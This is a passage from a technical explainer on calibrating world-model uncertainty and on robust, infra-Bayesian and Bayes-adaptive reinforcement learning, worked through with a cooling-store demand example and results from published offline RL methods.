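A world model can also be trained on past outcomes to estimate how accurate its own predictions are. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that generate video of the predicted results of a robot's actions. Such models often have billions of parameters, so training several copies takes a lot of compute. The team instead added one small network, called a probe, that takes the video model's internal activity as input.

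For each small part of the compressed predicted video, the probe outputs a probability q that the error is below a chosen threshold. It is trained with the Brier score, (q − y)², where y is 1 if the error is below the threshold and 0 otherwise. Like the CRPS, this is a proper score, so the expected loss is lowest when q equals the true frequency. If the video model consistently makes an error above the threshold, the probe is penalized for a high q every time, even if several copies of the model would have made the same error.

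Mei and colleagues measured calibration by grouping predictions with similar confidence and comparing each group's stated confidence with the share of its predictions that were accurate. On DROID, a varied set of robot recordings, the average gap was 7 percentage points and the largest was 17. They also tested a model trained on Bridge, a set of recordings of a different robot arm. In 50 new runs on that kind of arm, with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting, clutter, target objects or gripper attachments, the average gap was 10 points and the largest was 17. They report that calibration was only slightly better in familiar conditions.

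The confidence values were less good at separating accurate parts from inaccurate ones. Their correlation with error was −0.37 for a probe with a fixed threshold and −0.17 for one with an adjustable threshold, where −1 would be ideal. The team also generated several videos from the same model and measured how much they varied. That variation correlated with error at 0.42, against −0.36 for the probe, so the probe did slightly worse but needed only one video. RWM-U showed the opposite pattern, with good ranking but poor scale, although the two studies used different correlation measures and units of prediction.

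A confidence estimate also doesn't show whether a forecast is too high or too low. A perfectly calibrated probe for the cooling store would give demand a 29% chance of falling within 5 kWh of the forecast. The operator would learn that the forecast is poor, but would need the recorded bias to know that the store needs more cooling. Mei and colleagues guarantee calibration only within the training distribution, and they warn that their method may lose track of uncertain regions in long videos.

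### What the theory supports

Theoretical arguments for using disagreement to measure uncertainty usually assume that the model is well specified. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, for example, assumes that some setting of the network's parameters reproduces the true distribution. *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that disagreement rises and falls with a standard measure of epistemic uncertainty. It also gives conditions under which disagreement stays above zero away from the training data, though that disagreement can still be much smaller than a bias the models share.

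Young (2026) shows in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that disagreement can vanish while epistemic uncertainty remains, even when the networks can represent the best possible prediction. In a version of Young's example adapted to cooling, half of all buildings have an extra load that switches on only in heatwaves. Records from mild days, however long, can't show which buildings have it, but one heatwave could. The best prediction from mild-day records is a 50% chance that a building has the load. Networks trained on many such buildings all converge on that prediction, so their disagreement disappears.

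Young used a noisy version of the problem, in which the true epistemic uncertainty was always 0.368, to train ensembles of eight small networks. Disagreement among the networks fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end. Recalibration would not help, because a predicted probability of 50% is already well calibrated across buildings.

Young also derived how much an ensemble of linear models disagrees when each model has more weights than data points and fits the data exactly. The disagreement depends on α, the scale of the random starting weights, while the correct Bayesian standard deviation depends on τ, the scale of the prior. The ensemble's standard deviation is therefore α/τ times the correct one. This factor is the same for every prediction, so in this special case disagreement still ranks predictions correctly by uncertainty.

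Defenders of the disagreement measure can therefore reply that ranking errors is enough for many purposes. An engineer who subtracts a multiple of the disagreement from the reward can choose that multiple to correct any constant error in scale, as Singh acknowledges. A fixed multiple cannot correct a shortfall that grows from a factor of 6.6 to 42 as the prediction gets longer. Vakalis also found that disagreement ranked errors usefully in two other families of world model, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.42. Adding a measure of distance from the training data made the ranking slightly worse in both.

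*Simulation-based inference with deep ensembles* (2025) uses disagreement among networks to detect misspecification. The networks learn from simulations to infer a system's parameters from observations. If the simulator is wrong in a way that makes real observations look unlike any simulated ones, the networks receive unfamiliar inputs and may disagree. This works only when the misspecification shows up in the inputs. If the inputs don't include temperature, for example, the networks can't distinguish a hot day from any other, and the ensemble will agree on the wrong answer.

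### Repairing the estimate

The easiest repair is to recalibrate disagreement against errors on held-out data, with a separate multiplier for each lead time. Singh fitted multipliers to nine of the robot's recorded episodes and tested them on the tenth, repeating this for all ten. Coverage within one standard deviation came within 10 points of the 68% target at every lead time. Within two standard deviations, it was only 84% over 100 steps, against a target of 95%, so the method would understate rare large errors. The released model may have trained on those episodes. With models that had never seen the test episodes, the multipliers met the target in only 72 of 180 checks, though the overall average was close to the target.

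Large multipliers also magnify sampling error. A standard deviation estimated from five members is uncertain by about a third, so multiplying a disagreement of 0.2 kWh by 50 would give a spread that varies between roughly 7 and 13 kWh by chance alone. The weather forecasters' formula, variance = c + d × (ensemble variance), is better here because it can reduce to the constant c when disagreement carries no information. With either method, the operator must correct the average bias separately.

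A discrepancy term suits errors that vary with something the operator can measure. For the networks that lack a temperature reading, a term that depends on temperature could be fitted to measured demand to correct predictions that are 12 kWh too low on hot days and 4 kWh too high on others. With a Gaussian process prior, the term's uncertainty widens again at temperatures far from any in the record, up to a limit that the modeller has to choose. Recalibrated disagreement would not widen in response to an unusual temperature, because those networks don't have temperature as an input.

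Structurally different models help when the operator suspects a fault but has few outcomes to measure it with. Suppose a physical simulator that uses temperature predicts 119 kWh for a hot day while the networks predict 108. The predictions differ by 11 kWh, so at least one must be wrong by 5.5 kWh or more. Agreement between models doesn't put an upper limit on their error, which is why Jiménez and colleagues advise treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds and checking for bias separately. The models also need different data. If the engineer calibrated the simulator to the log that stops at 100 kWh, its prediction could match the networks' and be wrong by the same 9 kWh.

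For a cooling store with a year of measured demand, the discrepancy term is the best starting point because it gives the direction of the error as well as its size. Recalibrated disagreement is worth adding if it improves the forecast's score on held-out weeks. Neither can replace the missing data on heatwaves hotter than any in the record. A second model may show that the forecast is doubtful in those conditions, but the operator will need measurements from such a heatwave, perhaps from a similar building, to find out how large the error is.

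## Training against the worst plausible model

An estimate of a model's error helps a policy only if it changes what the policy does. Robust reinforcement learning uses the estimate in the most cautious way. It considers every model that the data leave plausible, then chooses the action whose worst result across those models is least bad.

Suppose the operator of the cooling store guards against any demand from 83 to 133 kWh, which is 2.5 standard deviations either side of the corrected forecast of 108 kWh. With a fill of q, the worst surplus costs q − 83 and the worst shortage costs 9 × (133 − q). Raising q increases the first and reduces the second, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal. This gives a fill of 128 kWh and a worst-case cost of 45. With the earlier fill of 120.8 kWh, the cost could reach 110.

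The calculation uses only the ends of the range and ignores how likely each demand is. If demand follows the normal distribution in the record, filling to 128 kWh costs 21 a day on average instead of 18. The operator pays the extra 3 a day to limit the cost of the worst day.

### The robust Bellman equation

In a task with many steps, the planner has to guard against whole transition models. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, defines the problem as an ordinary Markov decision process whose transition kernel P could be any member of an uncertainty set. The agent looks for the policy π with the highest value of

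min J_P(π),

where J_P(π) is the expected discounted reward of π when P supplies the transitions, and the minimum runs over every P in the set. Researchers have studied this problem since 1973 and often describe it as a game. The agent chooses a policy, and then an imaginary opponent, "nature", chooses the model that gives that policy the lowest reward.

In the simplest version, every state and action has its own collection of plausible next-state distributions, U(s, a). The equation for the value of an action then needs only one change:

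Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ min E[max Q(s′, a′)],

where the minimum runs over the distributions in U(s, a). A planner can start from any guess for Q and repeatedly replace the left side with the right. Each replacement is a backup, and every full round of backups shrinks the largest remaining error by at least a factor of γ.

For example, a backup might evaluate an action that can lead to three states, worth 10, 4 and 0. The model gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, so the average next-state value is 8.6. If the true probabilities can differ from the model's by a total variation distance of up to 0.1, the worst case moves 0.1 of the probability from the best state to the worst. The probabilities become 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, and the average falls to 7.6.

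Nature can repeat that seemingly modest loss at every step. The earlier agent receives a reward of 1 per step until it falls into a state that gives no reward. With γ = 0.99, a 0.1 chance of falling at each step cuts the value from 100 to about 9.

### Rectangular sets

These backups assume that the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning the model chosen for one state does not restrict the model chosen for any other. The name comes from the rectangle, where any permitted horizontal position can be paired with any permitted vertical one.

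Rectangularity makes the problem solvable because nature can choose the most harmful distribution one state at a time. For a fixed policy, nature faces an ordinary Markov decision process whose "actions" are the distributions it may choose. Without rectangularity, the most harmful choice in one state may rule out the most harmful choice in another, so a planner has to consider all the states together. Even checking whether a given policy's worst-case value falls below some threshold is then NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every large problem. Grand-Clément showed in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) that rectangular sets are in general the only ones that planners can solve with state-by-state backups.

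The drawback of a rectangular set is that it can combine errors that could never occur together. Suppose a forecast gets the weekend's total demand right, at 216 kWh, but may misplace up to 10 kWh between Saturday and Sunday. If Saturday's demand is 118 kWh, Sunday's must be 98. A rectangular set drops that link, so the worst case becomes 118 kWh on both days. The planner then prepares for a total of 236 kWh, which no plausible model predicts.

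The usual theory also assumes that the set is convex, meaning it includes every blend of its members. This can remove the benefit of learning. In an example from Grand-Clément's notes, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One always leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, but the agent does not know which is which. If it has to follow the same rule every time, it can guarantee at most half the possible reward, by choosing at random. If it can remember the first result, it can choose correctly from then on. With γ = 0.99, the two guarantees are about 25 and 49. Once the set includes all the blends, it contains a model in which both actions lead to the reward half the time, and memory no longer helps. A convex rectangular set is therefore a poor description of a fixed fault that the agent could identify by observation.

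### Penalties as robust planning

A learned world model usually has too many states for exact robust backups, so engineers instead lower the model's rewards wherever they doubt its predictions. Two methods from 2020 established this approach.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, trained policies in a learned model with the reward

r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where u estimates the model's error and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The worked backup shows why this resembles robust planning. Nature moved 0.1 of the probability between states whose values differed by 10, so it lowered the average by 0.1 × 10 = 1. If the model's total variation error is at most u, nature can never lower the average by more than u times the difference between the best and worst next-state values. Subtracting γ times that amount from the reward is therefore at least as cautious as the robust backup.

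Yu and colleagues proved that if u is never smaller than the error and λ is large enough, a policy's return in the penalised model is a lower bound on its real return. They write the difference between the imagined and real returns as a sum over the situations the policy visits in the model, so the agent can add up the penalties during imagined practice without knowing where the policy would go in reality.

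Neither condition is easy to meet. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, next-state values can differ by up to 100. An error of 0.01 would then require a penalty of 0.99, which nearly cancels the largest possible reward. The practical version of MOPO sets u to the variance that the learned networks predict, which is not guaranteed to be as large as the real error. Engineers therefore tune λ by experiment, and the guarantee no longer applies.

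*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) makes a sharper distinction, labeling a state-action pair "known" if it can guarantee that the model's total variation error there is at most α, and "unknown" otherwise. Known pairs follow the learned model, while unknown pairs lead to an extra state, HALT, which the agent can never leave and which gives a large negative reward at every step. In robust terms, the uncertainty set contains only the learned model at known pairs and includes the worst imaginable future at unknown ones.

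For state-action pairs classified as known, MOReL's guarantee includes the same model-error term as the original simulation lemma. This term grows with the square of the effective horizon, so the guarantee is weak for long tasks unless the model is extremely accurate on those pairs.

MOReL achieved the best results in 12 of 20 benchmark settings, against 5 for the best earlier method. These results are hard to credit to the HALT state, because Lu and colleagues found no such state in the released code, and the penalty there differed substantially from the published one. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the idea, ending an imagined run when it reaches an unreliable region, which is equivalent to entering a HALT state with zero reward. An engineer who copies this needs to check the sign of the rewards. If every step has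 a cost, as in the cooling store, ending the run early saves money in the model, so the policy may seek out the unreliable regions.

Yu and colleagues argue that a gradual penalty has an advantage over halting because it lets the policy take a few uncertain steps to reach a better region and then return to familiar states. Halting is safer when one bad step could do lasting damage.

### A walking robot trained with a penalty

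In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) used a MOPO-style penalty to train walking policies for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Their world model, RWM-O, has five prediction networks on a shared base, and the penalty is λ times the variance among the five predictions. In each round of training, 4,096 imagined robots walked for 100 time steps, or two seconds. The full 2,500 rounds total about a billion time steps, or 237 days of walking.

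The team compared several values of λ by testing the resulting policies outside the learned model:

| Penalty weight λ | Behaviour outside the model |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | Unstable, with collisions or a failure to walk |
| 1.0 | Effective walking |
| 2.0 or more | Standing still or making small, ineffective movements |

The policies with weak penalties earned high rewards inside the model, so the team could not have chosen λ from imagined reward alone. A weight of 1.0 might not suit another model, because the gap between disagreement and real error, which Singh measured in RWM-U, can differ between models.

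Li and colleagues also tested the method on three simulated robots: an arm, a humanoid and ANYmal D. It beat methods without an uncertainty penalty, most clearly at walking, where those methods led to falls and collisions. On the arm, several other methods were competitive, and omitting the penalty did less harm when the data covered the task well.

In the hardware test, an existing controller walked a real ANYmal D around a fenced-off area for about an hour, producing 180,000 recorded transitions. The team trained a policy on recorded data and ran it on the robot. Their video of the run is evidence that the method can work on hardware, but they give no score, so we can't tell how well. They found that real data and the penalty were not enough for fully stable learning. The reward calculation needed labels for when the robot's feet and knees touched something, which the recordings lacked,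 and adding simulated data with those labels made training more stable. The recordings also contained no falls, so the penalty worked partly by keeping the new policy close to what the old controller already did safely.

### Setting the size from documented error

A robust planner's guarantee depends on its uncertainty set containing the real system. If the set has a 95% chance of doing so, the policy has at least a 95% chance of earning its worst-case value or more, a result given as an exercise in Grand-Clément's notes. The guarantee applies to expected return, so a single run can still do worse.

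An engineer can build such a set from confidence intervals, which are wider where there are fewer observations. If a transition occurred in 5 of 100 trials, the usual 95% interval extends about 4 percentage points either side of 5%. With the same frequency over 10,000 trials, it extends about 0.4 points. But in a model with 1,000 such probabilities, about 50 of the true values would fall outside their intervals. To be 95% sure that every interval contains its true value, the engineer could use a 99.995% interval for each, which is about twice as wide. A rectangular planner then sets every probability to the most harmful end of its wider interval.

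Confidence intervals cover only the error that comes from limited data. If the model uses a single average for all days, even a very long record would give the operator a narrow set that excludes the truth on hot days. A misspecified model therefore needs a set sized from held-out errors, grouped by situation and lead time.

The table gives the robust fill for four ranges of demand, all centred on 108 kWh. The last column assumes the usual normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 kWh.

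| Range guarded against (kWh) | Fill (kWh) | Days short | Worst cost within the range | Actual average daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 to 118 | 116 | 21% | 18 | 20 |
| 92 to 124 | 120.8 | 10% | 29 | 18 |
| 83 to 133 | 128 | 2% | 45 | 21 |
| 68 to 148 | 140 | 0.1% | 72 | 32 |

Demand falls outside the narrowest range on about a third of days, so the actual average cost with that range is higher than the supposed worst case. With the widest range, the operator almost never runs short but wastes an average of 32 kWh a day.

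The range from 92 to 124 kWh reproduces the ordinary best fill. An operator who tuned the range for the lowest average cost would choose it, even though it leaves out 11% of days. To contain 99% of days, the operator would need a range close to 83 to 133 kWh. Li and colleagues tuned λ on test performance, which is like tuning the range for average cost. This can produce a good policy, but the resulting penalty no longer describes which errors are plausible.

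### The charge of excess caution

Critics of robust planning mainly object that it gives up too much to guard against events that hardly ever happen. The cooling store wastes more energy with a fill of 128 kWh, and a robot whose penalty is too large stands still. Rectangular sets make this worse by allowing impossible combinations of errors.

Part of the reply is that the record may not describe the future. In the version of the cooling store where a quarter of days are hot, an operator who ignores temperature pays about 26 per hot day with a fill of 120.8 kWh and 13 with a fill of 128. On mild days the larger fill costs 24 instead of 17. The larger fill therefore costs more on average for the mix of days in the record, but less if hot days rise above about 35% of the total. A robust fill can be worth its cost if the operator expects the mix to change but cannot say how much.

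Another reply is soft robustness, which plans for a mixture of the average case and the worst case. For the cooling store, the operator could minimise a weighted sum of the average cost and the worst cost over the range from 83 to 133 kWh. A 5% weight on the worst case gives a fill of 124.2 kWh. Any weight above about 8% gives 128 kWh, because each extra kWh reduces the worst cost by 9 but raises the average cost by less than 1. A weight that sounds moderate can therefore produce a plan as cautious as the fully robust one, so a designer should check the resulting actions before choosing a weight.

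A third approach is to change the shape of the set. In the Lightning-Does-not-Strike-Twice model, nature can depart from the central model only a limited number of times. For the agent that earns 1 per step, unlimited departures reduced the value from 100 to 9, while at most three departures reduce it to 73. The policy then depends on the state and the number of departures so far. Grand-Clément questions how an agent could count them, since it normally sees the next state but not the probabilities behind it. Counting is easier when a departure is a visible event, such as a heatwave or a failed pump.

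Another shape, the r-rectangular set, builds every transition from a few shared factors, so an error in one factor affects many states together. Linking states this way doesn't always reduce the caution that comes from guarding against impossible combinations of errors. Grand-Clément proves that if the reward doesn't depend on the next state, every policy that uses the same rule at each step has the same worst-case value as in the corresponding rectangular set.

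### When every complete model is false

Most research on learning in robust Markov decision processes assumes that the uncertainty set is centred on a known model, usually a simulator, and that the training data come from that model. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that this requires a sufficiently accurate simulator. An agent that learns directly from the real world may have no such model. If its candidate models are all complete descriptions of the world, they are likely all false, and Bayesian updating can still make the agent confident in one of them.

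Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, allows a hypothesis to be incomplete. In their version, a hypothesis gives a convex set of probability distributions for each action, and it is true if the real system always stays within those sets. The system may change over time or react to the agent's earlier actions. "Demand will be between 83 and 133 kWh" is such a hypothesis. It can be true even if the operator does not know how demand depends on temperature or on the people in the building.

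The agent values each action by its lowest expected reward within the hypothesis, as in robust planning, but it also learns which hypotheses to rely on. Several hypotheses can be true at once. Suppose the operator considers two ranges for demand, 83 to 133 kWh and 92 to 124 kWh. If demand always stays within the narrower range, a good learning algorithm's average cost will approach 29 or less, as the narrower hypothesis guarantees. If demand sometimes reaches 130 kWh, the narrower hypothesis is false, but the wider one still guarantees 45 or less.

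Appel and Kosoy proved limits on how much reward an agent loses while learning. For tasks with a finite number of states and actions, the total loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so with a hundred times as many episodes, the average loss per episode falls about tenfold. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can do as well. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), which studied repeated single decisions, also left efficient algorithms to later work.

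Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* how the infra-Bayesian framework separates two kinds of uncertainty. The agent averages over possibilities when it has grounds for assigning them probabilities, and assumes the worst when it has none, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. For example, a building operator could accept a weather forecast's 50% chance of a hot day and still plan for the worst about how the building will respond.

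Combining the two makes updating harder. Suppose hot and mild days are equally likely, and the operator cannot assign probabilities to two models of the building, A and B. On a mild day, the reward is 0 under A and 10 under B, whatever the operator does. On a hot day, a safe action earns a reward of 4 under both models, while a risky one earns 10 under A and 0 under B. The table gives the expected reward of each plan before the weather is known.

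| Plan for a hot day | Expected reward under A | Expected reward under B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Risky action | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The risky plan is better because it does well under the model in which mild days go badly. But if the day turns out hot and the operator considers only hot-day rewards, the worst-case reward is 4 for the safe action and 0 for the risky one, so the operator would abandon the plan.

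The infra-Bayesian update prevents this reversal. It represents each possibility by a weighted probability distribution and an added constant. When an observation rules out some outcomes, the update adds the reward expected from them to the constant. After a hot morning, model B's constant therefore includes the 5 points expected from mild days, and the risky action is still better, by 5 to 2. Ignoring those points would mean giving up the plan with the better guarantee every time the day turned out hot, so they should affect the decision even though the mild day did not happen.

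Aryal and colleagues built the first working agent of this kind, for repeated decisions with no changing state. Its worst-case regret was lower than that of classical agents in an environment with Knightian uncertainty. It also chose correctly in Newcomb's problem, where the reward depends on a prediction of the agent's choice, so the environment responds to the policy. When each hypothesis contains only one distribution, the agent behaves like an ordinary Bayesian agent.

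An infra-Bayesian agent still needs at least one true hypothesis. If every range the operator considers stops at 133 kWh and demand reaches 140 kWh, none of the guarantees holds.

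## Training for the average over plausible models

Bayesian reinforcement learning weights each model by its probability of being right and looks for the policy with the highest average return. A worst-case planner, by contrast, gives a model with a 1% chance of being right as much influence as one with a 60% chance, as long as both are in its uncertainty set. The Bayesian policy will sometimes risk an unfamiliar action, because the result helps to show which model is right and the agent can change course if it goes badly.

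### The Bayes-adaptive problem

Suppose the agent has K candidate models and does not know which one describes its surroundings. It holds a belief b, a list of K probabilities that begins as the posterior from past data. After each step it updates the belief by Bayes' rule, which Chen, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write as

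b′(i) ∝ b(i) × Pᵢ(s′ | s, a) × Rᵢ(r | s, a).

Pᵢ and Rᵢ are the probabilities that model i assigned to the observed next state and reward, respectively. If two models start at 50% each and assign the outcome probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, the belief in them moves to 75% and 25%.

Adding the belief to the state turns the problem back into an ordinary Markov decision process, known as a Bayes-adaptive one. The value of an action becomes

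Q((s, b), a) = E[r + γ max Q((s′, b′), a′)],

where the expectation averages over the models according to b. Every action now changes the belief as well as the state, so an action that earns little can still be worth taking if it improves later choices.

The agent's belief about which model is true depends on everything it has seen so far, so the best policy needs memory. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* treats the task as partially observable, where the hidden part of the state is the identity of the true model.

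### An arm that no one has tried

The same paper illustrates the value of memory with a two-armed bandit, in which an agent chooses 100 times between two actions, or arms, that each give a reward of 1 or 0. The data show that one arm gives a reward of 1 half the time, but they contain no trials of the other, which gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability p.

A worst-case agent never tries the unknown arm, because p could be 0, so it gets a reward of 0.5 per pull. Suppose every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. An agent that knew p would stay with the familiar arm in half of the cases, getting 0.5, and switch in the other half, getting 0.75 on average. Learning p can therefore raise the average reward to at most 0.625 per pull.

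A simple plan gets close to that limit. The agent tries the unknown arm ten times, then uses it from then on if it gave a reward at least six times.

| True p of the untried arm | Known arm only | Ten trials, then commit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Average over all p | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The whole gain comes from memory, as in Grand-Clément's example with two actions. Without memory, the agent earns 0.5 on average under the uniform prior, whatever its policy.

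Trained agents behaved in much the same way. The researchers fitted an ensemble to the data, and its members disagreed about ten times as much over the untried arm as over the familiar one. An agent with a large enough penalty for disagreement always chose the familiar arm. The Bayesian agent explored briefly, which slightly reduced its reward when p was below 0.5 and clearly increased it when p was above 0.5.

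### The cooling store with only ten past errors

The record for the cooling store has so far been long enough to pin down the average miss of 8 kWh and the standard deviation of 10 kWh. Suppose the operator has only ten past errors, with that same average and standard deviation. Averaging over every mean and spread that could have produced them, with a prior that favours none in particular, gives a Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal. Its 90th percentile gives a fill of

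108 + 1.383 × 10 × √(1 + 1/10) = 122.5 kWh,

compared with 120.8 kWh for a long record. With only five errors, the fill would be 124.8 kWh.

An operator who plans for the worst case would react far more strongly. The ten errors give a 95% interval of about 101 to 115 kWh for mean demand and an upper limit of about 18 kWh for the standard deviation. Guarding against every combination within those limits leads to a fill of about 132 kWh. If the ten errors describe demand correctly, that fill costs 24 a day, compared with 18 for the averaged fill.

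Testing is worthwhile here too if the operator logs only the cooling delivered. In that case, an operator who expects to run the store for years should begin by filling above 122.5 kWh, for the same reason that a few larger fills helped in Kumar and Mouchtaki's study.

### Approximating the Bayesian policy

Two counts describe the belief in the bandit, but most tasks have too many combinations of state and belief to enumerate. A common shortcut, described in *EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025), is to average the models into one and hold the belief fixed while planning. This discards the value of learning. In the bandit, both arms pay 0.5 under the averaged model, so the planner has no reason to try the unknown one. Ma and Lee compensate by rewarding the agent for visiting uncertain situations. This bonus suits an agent that is free to learn on the real system, whereas offline methods such as MOPO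 penalize uncertainty.

Domain randomisation can train a policy to learn about its environment as it acts, provided the policy has memory. At the start of each practice episode, the simulator draws new values for uncertain quantities such as friction, payload or sensor delay, without showing them to the policy. Maximising the average return over many such episodes is the Bayesian objective, with the randomisation ranges as the prior. A policy with memory can infer from a robot's first few steps that the floor is slippery and change its gait, while a policy without memory has to find a single gait that works tolerably on all floors.

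For the cooling store with ten past errors, the simulator could draw each episode's average miss from a normal distribution with mean 8 kWh and standard deviation 3.2 kWh, the standard error of the estimate. A well-trained policy that remembers recent errors would then learn to correct itself. After ten days in a new episode, its best estimate of the average miss would be halfway between 8 kWh and the average of the new errors. The simulator has to keep the same draw for the whole episode, because with a new draw every day the policy would learn to ignore past errors.

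Engineers often choose randomisation ranges by judgement, but they can instead derive them from recorded data by using a posterior over models. Chen and colleagues approximate the posterior with an ensemble of learned models and update each model's weight as an imagined run proceeds. On 10 of 12 benchmark datasets for simulated robots, predictions of states and rewards were more accurate with the updated weights than with equal weights. In a simulated fusion reactor, adding the updated weights to an existing controller cut its average tracking error from 71 to 28, and adding a tree search over future actions cut it to 21. The test reactor was itself a learned model, so these figures don't show how the controller would perform on a real one.

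They also kept a penalty for uncertainty, because in some situations every model in the ensemble may be wrong. Removing the penalty lowered average performance.

### NEUBAY on 33 datasets

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* tests how well the Bayesian approach works with no penalty at all. Its algorithm, NEUBAY, short for "neutral Bayesian", works as follows:

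1. Train 100 networks on the recorded data, to stand for the posterior.
2. Pick one network at random, and a point in a recorded episode along with everything that came before it.
3. Let the policy act in that network until the ensemble's disagreement exceeds the largest value found anywhere in the recorded data.
4. Update the policy, which has a memory, on a mixture of imagined and recorded experience, and repeat from step 2.

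Disagreement affects only the length of the runs, not the reward. Because the threshold comes from the same ensemble, a constant error in the scale of the disagreement cancels out. The method still doesn't detect a bias that all 100 networks share.

The imagined runs are long, typically 64 to 512 steps in most tasks, well past any safe horizon. Long runs reduce the weight of the agent's own value estimate. After H imagined steps, the agent adds up the imagined rewards and then adds γᴴ times its estimate of everything that follows. That estimate tends to be too high for unfamiliar actions, and NEUBAY has no penalty to lower it. With γ = 0.99, the estimate keeps 95% of its weight after 5 steps but only 8% after 250. Lowering the threshold to the 90th percentile of disagreement stopped most runs within ten steps, and the agent then grossly overestimated its returns and scored close to zero on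 16 datasets.

The scores in the next table use the benchmarks' scale, where 0 is roughly the level of random actions and 100 that of an expert.

| Tasks | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best conservative method with a learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running robots (D4RL) | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| The same robots, narrower data (NeoRL) | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Robotic hand (Adroit) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
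| Four-legged robot in a maze (AntMaze) | 6 | 28.9 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY lost on average in every group, though it had the best mean score to date on 7 of the 33 datasets, with a statistically significant lead on 3. The quality and variety of the data explain much of the pattern. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 datasets from poor policies. On data from moderately good policies, it was among the best on 5 of the 7 datasets that covered a fair range of situations, but only 3 of the 15 with narrow coverage. A conservative method does well on such narrow data by staying close to what the recorded policy did.

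The team also added a penalty to NEUBAY and left everything else unchanged. The averages below omit five hand and maze datasets on which NEUBAY scored about zero.

| Penalty weight | D4RL | NeoRL | Adroit | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 33.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 38.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |

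These averages don't show some large individual gains. On one dataset for the one-legged Hopper, a weight of 0.2 raised the score from 54 to 106. On another, recorded from random actions, a weight of 0.04 raised it from 25 to 48. A weight of 1 raised the score on one of the hand tasks from 21 to 36. The best weight differed each time, and an engineer could find it only by testing. The comparison also slightly favors the version without a penalty, because the team had tuned the other settings for that version.

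Memory mattered less on the robot tasks than one would expect from the bandit. Removing it lowered the average from 80.1 to 75.8 on the D4RL robots and raised it from 64.7 to 66.8 on the NeoRL ones. In the maze, the average fell from 43.2 to 1.3. The team's explanation is that a single observation of a walking robot often reveals enough about which model applies, whereas an agent in a maze has to learn the layout over time.

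The researchers tuned two settings per dataset by running the policy in the true environment, as the rival teams did. Someone with only recorded data and a model could not do that, so they would probably get lower scores.

### How a posterior becomes confident in a wrong model

All of this assumes that one of the candidate models is true or nearly so. If none is, the posterior still concentrates on the least wrong one, and the policy becomes less cautious as its uncertainty disappears.

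Suppose the operator of the cooling store considers two models. In one, the forecast is right on average. In the other, demand exceeds it by 20 kWh on average, as on hot days. Both have a standard deviation of 10 kWh. The true average miss is 8 kWh, so both are wrong, but the unbiased model is closer. Each day adds an average of

[(8 − 20)² − (8 − 0)²] / (2 × 10²) = 0.4

to the logarithm of the odds in its favour. After 100 days the odds are typically about e⁴⁰ to 1, which is certainty for any practical purpose.

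| Belief | Fill (kWh) | Actual average daily cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on each model, before any data | 128.5 | 21 |
| Certain of the unbiased model, after 100 days | 112.8 | 25 |
| Certain of the model with a 20 kWh bias | 132.8 | 25 |

The data made the decision worse. The operator expects a cost of 18 after those 100 days, so this belief doesn't reveal the problem. The unbiased model had an enormously higher likelihood than its rival, even though acting on either model costs the same. Likelihood measures how well a model predicts demand on all days, while the cost depends mostly on the upper tail of demand.

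A few odd observations can also determine which model scores best. Judging models by their likelihood is the same as judging them by the ignorance score, which has no upper limit on its penalty for an improbable outcome. If a faulty meter records a demand 60 kWh from a model's mean, that reading adds 18 to the penalty, about as much as 36 ordinary days. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) warns that with contaminated data the closest model may not be meaningful.

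An agent that chooses its actions also chooses its data, which can make a false belief persist. *Dynamic Decision-making Under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) studies Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one model from its posterior and acts as if it were true. In a two-armed bandit with misspecified models, the agent's beliefs could settle on the right model, settle on a wrong one or keep moving between them.

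### Slowing the posterior down

One remedy is to let the data count for less. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power w below 1:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihoodʷ.

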